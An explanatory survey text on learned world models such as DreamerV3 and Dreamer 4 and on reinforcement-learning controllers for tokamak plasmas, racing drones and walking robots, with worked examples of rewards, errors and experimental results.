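MuZero was designed to plan while it acts, whereas Google DeepMind's Dreamer systems practise beforehand inside a learned model. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that the third version, DreamerV3, beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. The preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), explains how it works.

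The model is *recurrent*, which means that it carries a memory from one step to the next:

m_t = f(m_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Here m is the memory, a is the action, and z is a *latent* state, a compressed version of what the program observes. The model predicts the next latent state from the memory alone. An encoder then compresses the real observation, and training makes the prediction and the encoding more similar. The model also learns to predict the reward and whether the game continues, and to reconstruct the original image.

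Once these predictions are good enough, the model can run without the game, starting from a moment in the stored experience. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and the reward, and this repeats for 15 steps. The actor and critic learn from these simulated sequences, using the critic's estimate of the rewards that would follow the last step. Meanwhile, the actor keeps playing the real game, and the new experience improves the model.

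DreamerV3 relies on image reconstruction, which MuZero avoids as wasteful. Hafner and colleagues found on 14 tasks that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on what the model learned from reconstructing its inputs, and less on what it learned from rewards and values. This is probably because rewards are rare in many tasks, while every image contains something to learn from.

#### Diamonds in Minecraft

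The best-known test of Dreamer is the video game Minecraft, which takes place in a randomly generated world of blocks. To get a diamond, a player must first obtain a series of other items, from logs and planks to an iron pickaxe, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes in total. DreamerV3 learned without human demonstrations. It received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode, as well as tiny rewards for health. It found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in all ten training runs, each of which used one graphics processor for about nine days. None of the other algorithms in the comparison found any diamonds.

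DreamerV3 was still far from reliable. At the end of training, it found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. The task was also easier than the ordinary game. Crafting an item took a single command, the program did not have to hold down a key for a long time to break a block, and the 12 rewards guided it towards the diamond.

Dreamer 4 learned without playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including video, mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of events. First, a large video model learned to predict what follows an action. The policy then learned to imitate the players, while a reward predictor used the log to learn when a player had completed one of 20 tasks. Finally, the policy improved through reinforcement learning inside the video model.

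The test consisted of 1,000 hour-long games with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A policy based on Google's Gemma 3 model, which only imitated the players, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent learned from about 100 times as much video as Dreamer 4 but rarely got further than making sticks.

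The diamond rates, 0.4% and 0.7%, are not directly comparable. Dreamer 4 had harder controls, but it also had human examples, twice as much time per game, and a fixed sequence of prompts specifying which item to get next.

People playing inside Dreamer 4's video model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the model keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. Murphy adds that the model is slower than earlier Dreamer models but accurate enough to train a policy without new real experience.

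### How learned models mislead

In a long prediction, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so errors compound. If a model is right 99% of the time at each step, and any mistake makes every later step wrong, a 15-step prediction is entirely right about 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵), and a 100-step prediction about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real errors are often small, and some make no difference to the decision. But a small error can lead the model into a situation unlike anything in its data, where the next error is larger.

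The simplest remedy is to keep imagined sequences short, which is why DreamerV3 generates only 15 steps at a time and starts each sequence from a real moment. Shorter sequences make the system rely more on the critic, whose estimates can also be wrong. Dreamer 4 uses further measures against drift, such as adding a little noise to the earlier frames when it generates a new one, which makes the model less sensitive to small flaws in its own output.

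A policy can also exploit the model's errors. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5, but the model's estimate of each is randomly 0.2 too high or too low. The chance that all ten estimates are too low is 1 in 1,024, so the highest estimate will almost certainly be 0.7, and the program will pick that action because of the error. A policy in training tries far more than ten actions, and it will tend to move towards any situation where the model wrongly predicts a reward. Its score in the model can then keep rising while its real performance gets worse.

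DreamerV3 can correct its model's errors because it keeps returning to the real game. If the model predicts a reward that doesn't exist, the actor pursues it and fails, and the failure becomes training data. Dreamer 4 had no such check, so Hafner and colleagues penalised its policy for straying far from the behaviour of the human players in the recordings. They also trained the video model on a representative sample of play, without favouring successful clips, so that it would not overpredict success.

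Another remedy is an *ensemble*, a set of models that learn from the same data but start with different random weights. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. The program can then subtract an uncertainty penalty:

adjusted reward = average prediction − β · disagreement

Say five models predict rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for an unfamiliar action, and all five predict 0.25 for a familiar one. The unfamiliar action has the higher average, 0.3, but its predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.32. With β = 1, its adjusted reward is about −0.02, so the program chooses the familiar action.

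A large penalty also discourages good actions that are rare in the data. An ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members disagree. If the recordings never show a robot dropping a cup, all five models may predict that the robot will never drop one.

### Do robot video models follow the actions?

Robotics researchers increasingly use large video generators as learned simulators. The model takes a camera image and a sequence of arm movements and generates a video of what would happen. A policy can then practise in these videos. But *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a realistic video has little value for control if it doesn't match the action.

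Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, checked six models against a conventional simulator that carried out the same movements from the same starting point. The 1,750 test sequences covered 50 tasks. Some came from expert demonstrations, and others were feasible movements that the experts had not made in that situation, such as slightly altered versions of the experts' movements or movements chosen by a learned policy.

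All six models did worse on the other movements when they had learned only from expert demonstrations. The average error in the path of the robot's grippers, on a measure that also counts rotation, grew by 1 to 3.5 centimetres. The share of videos with visual faults, such as a broken or vanishing arm, rose by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points. These errors arise where a simulator is most needed, because a policy that is still learning will make many movements that no expert would.

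More varied training data reduced the errors of all six models. For one of them, Motus, the average path error over the whole test fell from 5.5 to 2.9 centimetres. Chen and colleagues also built their own model, WorldSync, which trains partly on pairs of videos with the same start but different actions. These pairs teach it what difference the action makes.

The researchers then trained real robots' policies further in WorldSync and, for comparison, in an existing model that had learned from expert demonstrations. With WorldSync, success at packing a box rose from 40% to 60%, while the existing model brought no improvement. Success at putting pens in a holder rose from 72% to 88% with WorldSync and fell to 64% with the existing model. Each rate comes from 25 attempts, so the fall from 72% to 64% is a difference of two attempts. The comparison also does not show how much of the gain came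 from WorldSync's design and how much from its broader data.

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models show failure when an action should fail. They altered successful movements in six ways, such as weakening the grip or releasing an object too early, and used automated judges to check whether the video still showed success. Across 12 model configurations, the share of failures shown in the videos ranged from 13% to 87%. All six configurations that take raw movement commands scored below 50%. A policy trained in a model that misses these failures could learn to grip too weakly.

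Larger models did not reliably do better. The 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo preserved 49% of failures, and the 14-billion-parameter version preserved 13%. Extra training on mostly successful demonstrations raised the smaller model's completion of normal tasks from 14% to 92%, but its share of preserved failures fell from 49% to 23%. Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to training data in which failures are rare. A high score on this test can also result from poor video quality, because a model that rarely shows a recognisable success will rarely show a false one.

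### Using the model only to choose actions

Given these errors, relying less on the model may be safer. *Q-Learning with World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces QWM, a method that uses the model only to choose actions and trains the policy and value estimates entirely on real outcomes. QWM builds on Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s.

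Before each action, the policy proposes several candidates and the model predicts where each would lead. The policy then proposes actions for those predicted states, and so on for a few steps. Each candidate gets the score

½ · Q(s, a) + ½ · [r + λ · V(s′)]

where s′ is the predicted next state and V(s′) is the value the search finds there. The first half does not depend on the model at all. The researchers got the best results with λ = 0.2, which gives the predicted future a fairly small weight.

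If the model is wrong, the robot may choose a poor action, but it still learns from the real outcome. MuZero, by contrast, uses its search results as training targets, so the model's errors can pass into the policy.

Dong and colleagues tested QWM on robot-arm tasks, using a conventional simulator in place of the real world. Adding the search helped two existing Q-learning methods learn from fewer trials, with especially clear gains on a long task that required assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it. TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2, two rival methods that also use a learned model's predictions in training, succeeded only at lifting an object within the reported training time.

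Looking two steps ahead generally worked best, since deeper searches depend more on the model's predictions. Considering too many candidate actions sometimes made the results worse, probably because each extra candidate is another chance to pick an action whose value is overestimated.

The search also takes time before every action. For tasks with camera images, QWM used a video model with 5 billion parameters, which was practical to run only while collecting training data, not in the final tests. Even so, the resulting policies did better overall than those trained without it.

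## How did reward-trained controllers come to steer fusion plasmas?

QWM searches before every action, but the controller of a fusion machine often does not have time to do this. Reward-trained controllers on these machines therefore learn beforehand, usually in a physics simulator and sometimes in a model learned from past experiments.

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into ions and electrons. Researchers hope to generate electricity by fusing nuclei in the plasma. They often stretch the plasma vertically to help it keep its heat, but this also makes it unstable. If it drifts slightly up or down, the drift grows exponentially unless the magnetic coils push it back. In one experiment described below, an uncorrected drift would have grown about 2.7-fold every 0.7 milliseconds.

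Losing control of the plasma can end in a *disruption*, a sudden collapse that may damage the machine. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that 38% of 251 recent plasma pulses, or *discharges*, on the Chinese tokamak EXL-50U disrupted, mostly because the plasma drifted vertically.

The conventional solution is a set of nested controllers. Engineers first calculate the coil currents that should produce the plasma they want. Separate feedback controllers then correct the plasma's height, radial position and current. These are usually *PID* controllers, which respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. An outer loop estimates the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and adjusts the coils again. On DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States,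 the shape loop runs 4,000 times a second and the vertical loop 20,000 times (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025). Such systems usually work well, but engineers must keep the loops from interfering with one another and redo much of the design for each new shape.

### One network for 19 coils

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced the nested loops with a single neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network receives about 90 magnetic and current measurements and the targets, and sets the voltage of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

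The reward has to combine many objectives, such as the plasma's current, its position and dozens of points on its boundary. The program converts the error in each objective into a quality between 0 and 1, then combines the qualities into one number. One of the combining rules was a geometric mean, which with equal weights is

R = (q₁ · q₂ · ... · qₙ)^(1/n)

If three objectives have qualities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the reward is 0.43. Raising the worst quality by 0.1 increases the reward to 0.55, while raising one of the good ones by 0.1 increases it only to 0.45. With an ordinary average, both improvements would increase the reward equally, so a policy could score well while neglecting one objective.

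The researchers rewarded only the outcomes they cared about. When they rewarded just a target position and current, the policy made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. To get an elongated plasma, they would have had to include elongation in the reward.

#### The simulator and its errors

The simulator calculates how currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma affect one another, and assumes that magnetic forces balance the plasma's pressure at every moment. It does not predict how heat and current spread inside the plasma, so Degrave and colleagues chose the plasma's resistance, pressure and current distribution at random for each run, within ranges taken from past experiments. The policy could not observe these values, so it had to learn to work across the whole range. The researchers limited this technique, known as domain randomisation, to the quantities that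 were uncertain. They also simulated sensor noise, delays and errors in the power supplies.

The simulator was still known to be inaccurate under some conditions, so the researchers kept the policy away from them by lowering the reward there or ending the run with a large penalty. For example, TCV's power supplies can stick at zero when a coil's current changes direction. With a penalty for currents near zero, the policy learned to apply a higher voltage when reversing a current, which avoided the problem on the real machine.

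Training used an actor–critic method. The actor had to produce its commands within 50 microseconds, so it was a small network with about 266,000 parameters. The critic was needed only during training, so it could be larger, with about 718,000 parameters and a memory of earlier measurements. A critic with 3.4 million parameters but no memory did worse, probably because a single set of measurements contains too little information about the plasma's state. Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

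#### Results on the machine

In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the network, which ran without further tuning. The table gives root-mean-square errors.

| Plasma | Error in current (kA) | Error in shape (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of changes in current, shape and position | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Strongly elongated | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
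| Negative triangularity, a reversed D shape | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several points | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Degrave and colleagues considered errors of up to 5 kA and 2 cm reasonable for the basic sequence, which reached 150 kA. They inferred the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, using a method typically accurate to about 1 cm, so differences of a few millimetres in the last column mean little.

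The most unusual experiment produced "droplets", two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. The network held both for the full 200 milliseconds of the test while increasing their currents. The researchers prepared for this experiment by changing the simulator's starting state and writing a reward for steady positions and rising currents.

Degrave and colleagues think that existing methods could probably stabilise droplets too, but only after engineers put great effort into planning the coil currents, building real-time estimators and tuning the controllers. Conventional control already worked for more ordinary shapes. The experiments are good evidence that learning can save design work, but they do not show that it can hold plasmas that other methods cannot. The network also left small steady errors in some quantities and was not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. For machines that cannot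 tolerate certain disruptions, Degrave and colleagues recommend a backup such as a simpler controller.

### Magnetic control on other machines

Subbotin and colleagues brought this kind of control to DIII-D, where one network replaced both the shape controller and its real-time estimate of the plasma's boundary. They trained their first controllers on simulated plasmas that cooled during each run because the simulation included no external heating. In a strongly heated real plasma, the outer edge moved much closer to the wall than intended. For the second set, the researchers held the temperature and density constant within each run and varied them between runs. These controllers performed equally well at every pressure tested.

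In 11 discharges with the second set, the plasma's centre was usually within 0.7 cm of its target. The *X-point*, where the magnetic boundary crosses itself, was typically about 4 cm from its target vertically. The X-point's position depends on the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which the researchers had not controlled in training.

Sensors also fail during experiments. Sorokin (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, describes a policy trained with a random 30% of its magnetic sensors hidden in each run, so that it would not need a separate backup controller for each combination of failures. The training also included sudden changes of target among 120 recorded plasma shapes. On DIII-D, the policy directly commanded the coils in two manoeuvres in which the plasma's shape changed.

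The work on EXL-50U allows a more direct comparison with conventional control. Xing and colleagues trained a policy to control only the plasma's height, with the reward

r = |previous distance from target| − |present distance from target|

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. The policy ran in more than ten real discharges. In seven of them, the researchers compared 100 milliseconds under the usual PID controller with the next 100 milliseconds under the policy. Both typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 millimetres, and the policy used less coil voltage every time. But the policy always ran second, so changes in the plasma could account for some of the difference. In one discharge, control became visibly worse once the plasma current began to ramp down, because the policy was not updated as the plasma changed.

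In simulation, the researchers tested how well each controller could move the plasma up by 5 cm and back. The learned policy had an error score of 14.1, compared with 6.7 for PID, on a measure that gives later errors more weight, but it used about a third less voltage. The researchers then added a correction for accumulated error, a standard part of PID control. With this correction, the policy scored 3.1, the best of the five controllers tested, and still used less voltage than PID.

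### Control from recorded discharges

Physics simulators predict the magnetic behaviour of a plasma well, but they are less reliable for temperature and rotation in its interior. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained an ensemble of 25 recurrent networks on about 16,000 recorded DIII-D discharges to predict the plasma's state 20 milliseconds ahead. Each practice run used one network chosen at random, so the policy could not rely on the errors of any single one.

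The policy adjusts the heating beams, microwave heating and gas supply to make either the rotation or the electron temperature match a target profile, which gives the desired value at each distance from the plasma's centre. Its reward is

R = −‖e‖² − 0.1·(Δβ)² − 0.2·‖I‖²

where e is the difference between the target and actual profiles. Δβ is the departure of the plasma's normalised pressure from its average in the main phase of the discharge, because the researchers wanted to change the profile without disturbing the pressure much. I is a slowly fading sum of past errors:

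I_t = 0.9·I_{t−1} + e_t

If an error of 1 persists, I approaches 10 and the last term grows to 0.2 × 10² = 20. The penalty per step therefore rises from 1.2 on the first step to about 21.

The policy also receives a summary of the model's memory, which helps it distinguish plasmas that look alike but are about to behave differently. Adding this summary raised the simulated return for rotation from −383 to −299. When Sonker and colleagues tested the same policies in a separately designed model, the return rose less, from −372 to −345, so some of the original gain may have been specific to the model used in training.

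#### Training on rougher measurements

The ensemble learned from smooth measurements reconstructed after each discharge, but a controller must use the rougher ones available in real time. Sonker and colleagues trained another network, on about 5,000 discharges, to convert the smooth measurements into rougher, real-time-style ones. During training, the policy received the converted measurements, while the model and the reward still used the smooth ones. The table shows the returns in simulation when the policy acted on real-time-style measurements, with returns closer to zero being better.

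| Profile and test model | Trained on smooth measurements | Trained on real-time-style measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, original type of model | −1,032 | −405 |
| Rotation, separate model | −1,544 | −482 |
| Temperature, original type of model | −353 | −247 |
| Temperature, separate model | −604 | −357 |

The same converter produced the measurements for the tests, so these gains depend on how well it imitates the instruments. A check on recorded data was encouraging, with a correlation of 0.97 between the policy's commands from converted measurements and its commands from actual real-time measurements.

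Each policy then controlled one real discharge. The root-mean-square error for rotation was 27.4 km/s, or about 20% of the average target. The electron temperature result was poor, with an error of 0.72 keV, or 52%, and the plasma was on average 0.56 keV too hot. The temperature was already rising sharply when the controller took over. Sonker and colleagues call the two discharges demonstrations. No other controller ran for comparison, so they do not establish how well the method works, but they do show that a policy trained entirely in a learned model can run on the real machine with its real-time instruments.

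#### Avoiding tearing instabilities

In a *tearing instability*, magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, which lets energy escape and often leads to a disruption. Calculating the risk from physics is too slow for real-time control. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used a network trained on DIII-D data to predict the plasma's pressure and its "tearability" T, a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of tearing, 25 milliseconds ahead. Their reward was

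- β, the normalised pressure, if T is below a threshold k
- k − T otherwise

With a tearability threshold of k = 0.5, the reward for a plasma with a pressure of 2.3 is 2.3 if its tearability is 0.4, but −0.1 if its tearability is 0.6. The policy therefore learns to raise the pressure but to prioritise staying below the threshold. It controls the total power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma's upper part. Each training example started from a recorded state and covered only the next 25 milliseconds, so prediction errors could not compound.

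Under a conventional controller set to hold the pressure at 2.3, the plasma tore after 2.6 seconds and disrupted half a second later. The learned controllers with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 kept the plasma free of disruptive instability until the planned end of its main phase. The most cautious controller, with a threshold of 0.2, failed at 5.5 seconds. It tried to reduce the beam power further, but the power was already at a lower limit that the researchers had set on the machine and left out of training.

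Seo and colleagues tested each threshold in only one main discharge. They estimated tearability afterwards with the predictor, so a low estimate is weaker evidence than the plasma's survival. The conventional controller only aimed for a fixed pressure, so it is hard to separate the benefit of reward-driven learning from the benefit of having a forecast.

#### The PACMAN experiments

DIII-D now has a common framework, called PACMAN, for running learned predictors and controllers. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments with it, only one of which used reinforcement learning.

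| Purpose | How the system chose its commands |
|---|---|
| Control pressure and create internal barriers that hold in heat | Policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator |
| Prevent tearing | Learned predictor with fixed thresholds |
| Predict bursts at the plasma's edge | Learned predictor, which passed its forecast to a separate controller |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Learned detector with a simple proportional correction |
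| Control profiles such as rotation and density | Learned model with planning during the discharge |

The framework has also run two other controllers trained by reinforcement learning, one for tearing and one for pressure. In the tearing experiment listed here, the system used a forecast to guide control, without a reward-trained policy. It re-aimed one microwave source when the predicted probability of tearing passed 10%, and a second when it passed 20%.

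A controller can plan while acting if the plasma properties it controls change slowly and its model is simple enough. Sonker and colleagues found that planning with their ensemble took 42 milliseconds to come close to their policy's simulated performance, while the policy needed 0.29 milliseconds. DIII-D allows only 20 milliseconds per step for this task, and measurements take up about half of that. The PACMAN planner took about 15 milliseconds because it used a simpler, linear approximation of the plasma.

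PACMAN limits every command to a safe range, whatever produced it. If an essential measurement is missing or two controllers disagree, it sends no command. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action.

### Results only in simulation

Two studies from late 2026 attempted broader tasks, but their policies have not been tested on a real machine. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for the start-up phase of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The policy had to increase the current and density of a small plasma resting against the wall, then detach the plasma and hold it in a new shape. Because the policy could earn a good reward by keeping the plasma against the wall, the researchers added a bonus for detaching it.

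The policy held the detached plasma to the end in 58% of 1,024 test scenarios. The rate was over 70% for target currents below 300 kA and 28% for higher ones, some of which may be impossible without external heating. Adishchev and colleagues intend the policy for planning experiments and say a conventional controller can perform better in real-time use.

Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, simulated a plasma on the scale of ITER, the international reactor under construction. Their policy controls both the heat energy stored in the plasma and the *safety factor*, which describes how tightly the magnetic field lines twist and affects stability. It does so by changing the plasma current, the heating power and the elongation, each of which can affect both targets. The reward is

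r = 2/(1 + exp(k_W·|e_W|)) × 2/(1 + exp(k_q·|e_q|))

where e_W and e_q are the errors in energy and safety factor. Each factor is 1 when its error is zero. It falls to 0.1 at an energy error of 200 megajoules (MJ) or a safety-factor error of 2.

The policy brought both the energy and the safety factor within 5% of their targets in 85 of 100 tests. In most of the failures, the current and heating were at their limits, and the policy kept the energy on target but not the safety factor. The reward encouraged this choice. With targets of 400 MJ for the energy and 3 for the safety factor, for example, a 5% error is 20 MJ or 0.15. The energy error is 10% of the way to its low-reward point, but the safety factor error is only 7.5% of the way.

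Choi and colleagues also tested the policy, without retraining, in two versions of the simulator with different assumptions about heat flow, density and heating. The overall error was 5.3% in one and 4.3% in the other, compared with 3.2% in the original, although the targets differed. In another test, they added 50 MJ to the energy measurement. The policy reduced the heating until the reading returned to about 273 MJ, close to the target of 270 MJ, which left the true energy at about 223 MJ. It was evidently responding to measurements instead of repeating memorised settings, but it could not detect the sensor error. The simulation also left out the response times of the coils and heating beams, which a controller on a real machine would have to handle.

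## How well do reward-trained controllers work on robots, aircraft and buildings?

The fusion policies each controlled a handful of short discharges, too few to show how often they would fail. Drone racing gives a much better measure of how a reward-trained controller performs on a physical machine, because a drone can fly hundreds of laps in a week and human champions can fly the same track.

### Swift

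In first-person-view drone racing, pilots wear headsets that show the view from the drone's camera and steer quadcopters through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions using only its onboard sensors and computer.

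Swift's perception system estimates the drone's position and speed from camera images and motion readings. A neural network finds the gate corners in the images, and the system uses these and a map of the track to correct drift in the estimate. The policy is a small network with two layers of 128 units. It takes the corrected estimate, the position of the next gate and its own last command, and outputs total thrust and three rotation rates, the same kinds of command a human pilot gives. A conventional controller converts these into motor commands.

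The reward at each step is

r = λ₁·(d_{t−1} − d_t) + λ₂·exp(λ₃·δ⁴) + r_cmd − r_crash

where d is the distance to the centre of the next gate, δ is the angle between the camera's line of sight and that gate, and the λs are constants. The first term rewards progress. The second rewards keeping the gate in view, which makes the position estimate more accurate. The third encourages smooth commands, and the last is a penalty of 5 for hitting a gate or leaving the permitted area, which also ends the run. Each run lasts at most 1,500 steps, so a faster drone covers more of the track and collects more reward.

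Training used an actor–critic method with 100 simulated drones, each starting at a random gate. It took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation.

#### Correcting the simulator with real flights

The simulator included the battery's voltage and predicted individual motor commands to within 1%. But a policy trained only in simulation still performs poorly on a real drone unless something corrects the remaining errors in the physics and perception.

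To measure those errors, Kaufmann and colleagues flew a drone around the real track for about 50 seconds using the first policy, while external motion-capture cameras recorded its exact position. They then fitted two *residual models*, which predict the difference between the simulator and reality.

The model for the physics is a look-up. For any situation in the simulator, it finds the five most similar moments in the recorded flights and averages their errors in acceleration:

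a = a_sim(s, c) + a_res(s, c)

where s is the drone's state and c is the thrust command. If the real drone accelerated 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m/s² less than predicted in those five moments, the simulator subtracts 1.0.

Perception errors are more random, since the same manoeuvre can produce a different drift each time. The researchers modelled them with *Gaussian processes*, which give a range of plausible errors instead of one prediction. Each practice flight then included a different, realistic pattern of drift. The policy trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. Repeating the whole procedure brought almost no further improvement.

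In simulated tests with perfect position information and simple physics, a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path had the fastest lap. With realistic physics or perception errors, neither it nor a policy trained with domain randomisation could complete a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had data from the real track. When they gave the other methods the same model of perception errors, those methods improved, but only Swift reliably completed the course.

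#### The races

The human pilots had a week to practise on the track, and their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's. Each race was three laps.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP world cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

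Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. It lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by flying slower.

Swift's policy had no information about the other drone, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind, whereas human pilots can slow down to protect a lead. Human pilots can also often continue after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do. Swift reacted much faster, in about 40 milliseconds against 220 for expert pilots, but its camera took only a quarter as many images per second as theirs. Its perception system could fail if the lighting changed.

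### The autonomous races of 2025 and 2026

Swift's method needs motion capture at the track to measure the errors. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that did not need it and was competitive with a champion pilot. In April 2025, a competition in Abu Dhabi banned all external tracking, did not let teams measure the track precisely, and gave every team the same type of drone, with a single camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, from Delft University of Technology.

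MonoRace relied on domain randomisation, varying dozens of physical parameters such as drag and the strength of each motor. It trained most of its policies with variations of 40% or 50%. For example, if a motor's nominal response time is 25 milliseconds, a variation of 50% means the policy trains on drones with response times from 12.5 to 37.5 milliseconds. The disadvantage of such a wide range is that the policy has to leave a margin for drones that handle worse than the one it will fly.

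The team could choose how large a safety margin each policy left. The safest policy, M23, took about 23 seconds for two laps and succeeded in 88% of 43 flights. The fastest, M16, began as a copy of another policy and was trained further with several parameters varied over narrower ranges. Its best time was 16.56 seconds, and it reached about 100 km/h. Unlike Swift's policy, these networks controlled the motors directly, 500 times a second, and were small enough to run on the drone's flight-control chip.

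Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates did not, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce errors in the vision system. Another policy, M17, crashed twice in seven flights when hard turns pushed the accelerometer past its limit. Bahnam and colleagues then had the system use the acceleration predicted by a physical model of the drone whenever the accelerometer passed its limit, and the remaining three flights succeeded.

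MonoRace beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. None of the three finished their heats against it, and MonoRace also failed to finish the final. The fastest human time in the other heats was 19.14 seconds, compared with MonoRace's 16.59 in the semi-final. The drones of at least two other autonomous teams failed to finish and lost to human pilots. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that a rival entry built from separate planning and control modules reached only 43 km/h in the main time trial. The two systems also had different vision software, so the gap in speed does not measure the benefit of learning.

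#### A human win in 2026

At the next championship, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat the autonomous drone of TII Racing, an Abu Dhabi team, by five heats to four. The drone flew the fastest lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds (tbreak, *Man vs Machine*). Kim often let it take the lead, flew cleanly behind it and waited for it to crash (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. A researcher on the team told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting and air disturbed by other drones could make it lose control.

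Racing several drones at once is harder still. In 2025, MonoRace could not detect other drones and flew into one while lapping them. In a four-drone race at the 2026 championship, only one drone completed the track.

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing policies against one another. When four copies of a policy trained alone raced in simulation, there was an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate, because all the copies chose the same racing line. Training four policies together taught them to avoid their training partners, but not unfamiliar opponents. The best method used a *league*, in which the learner raced its own earlier versions as well as policies trained in other ways. The resulting policy averaged 4.96 seconds per lap, against 4.93 for the policies trained alone, and crashed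 about half as often.

The league-trained policy then raced Schaepper, by now a five-time Swiss champion, on the 75-metre circuit used in earlier studies.

| Race | Course completed by the policy | Course completed by Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | 100% |
| One drone against Schaepper | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 92% | 58% |

Schaepper took greater risks as he tried to catch up, and often crashed. He flew only nine races against the autonomous drones, which received their positions from motion capture while he had only his camera view. The results are good evidence that a policy can learn to race among other drones, but not that it could do so using its own sensors.

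Each of these policies was trained for a particular track. The AI Grand Prix, which attracted about 3,000 teams in 2026, tested drones on a course where the exact positions of the gates were unknown in advance. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that a Czech team reached the final by finishing ninth in the semi-final, with a drone that cautiously looked for one gate at a time. A faster rival hit the frame of the first gate and broke apart.

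### Walking robots

A walking robot has to cope with ground it has never encountered. Engineers usually train it in simulation, with thousands of robots practising in parallel on a graphics processor. Simulated falls do no damage, and the terrain can become harder as the policy improves. Each robot's return is noisy, but averaging over 4,096 independent runs, for example, reduces the random error by a factor of √4,096, or 64.

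Domain randomisation creates a difficulty here, because the best way to walk depends on values, such as the friction of the ground, that the real robot cannot measure directly. A common solution has two stages:

1. A *teacher* policy learns by reinforcement learning with full information from the simulator, including the exact shape of the ground and its friction.
2. A *student* policy receives only what the robot's sensors would provide, usually with a short history. It learns to copy the teacher by reducing ‖π_student(o) − π_teacher(s)‖², where o is the sensor readings and s is the full state.

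The student can use its recent sensor readings to infer some of what it cannot measure. If the robot's feet slipped on the last few steps, the ground is probably slippery, and the student learns how to respond by copying the teacher's actions. *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) used this method to train a four-legged robot with no camera. The robot walked over mud, snow and rubble, which were not part of its training.

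Some newer systems train in a single stage. *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full information only to the critic, which the finished robot does not need. Its policy for a humanoid robot receives a 36 × 36 pixel depth image and readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors, and commands 21 joints 50 times a second.

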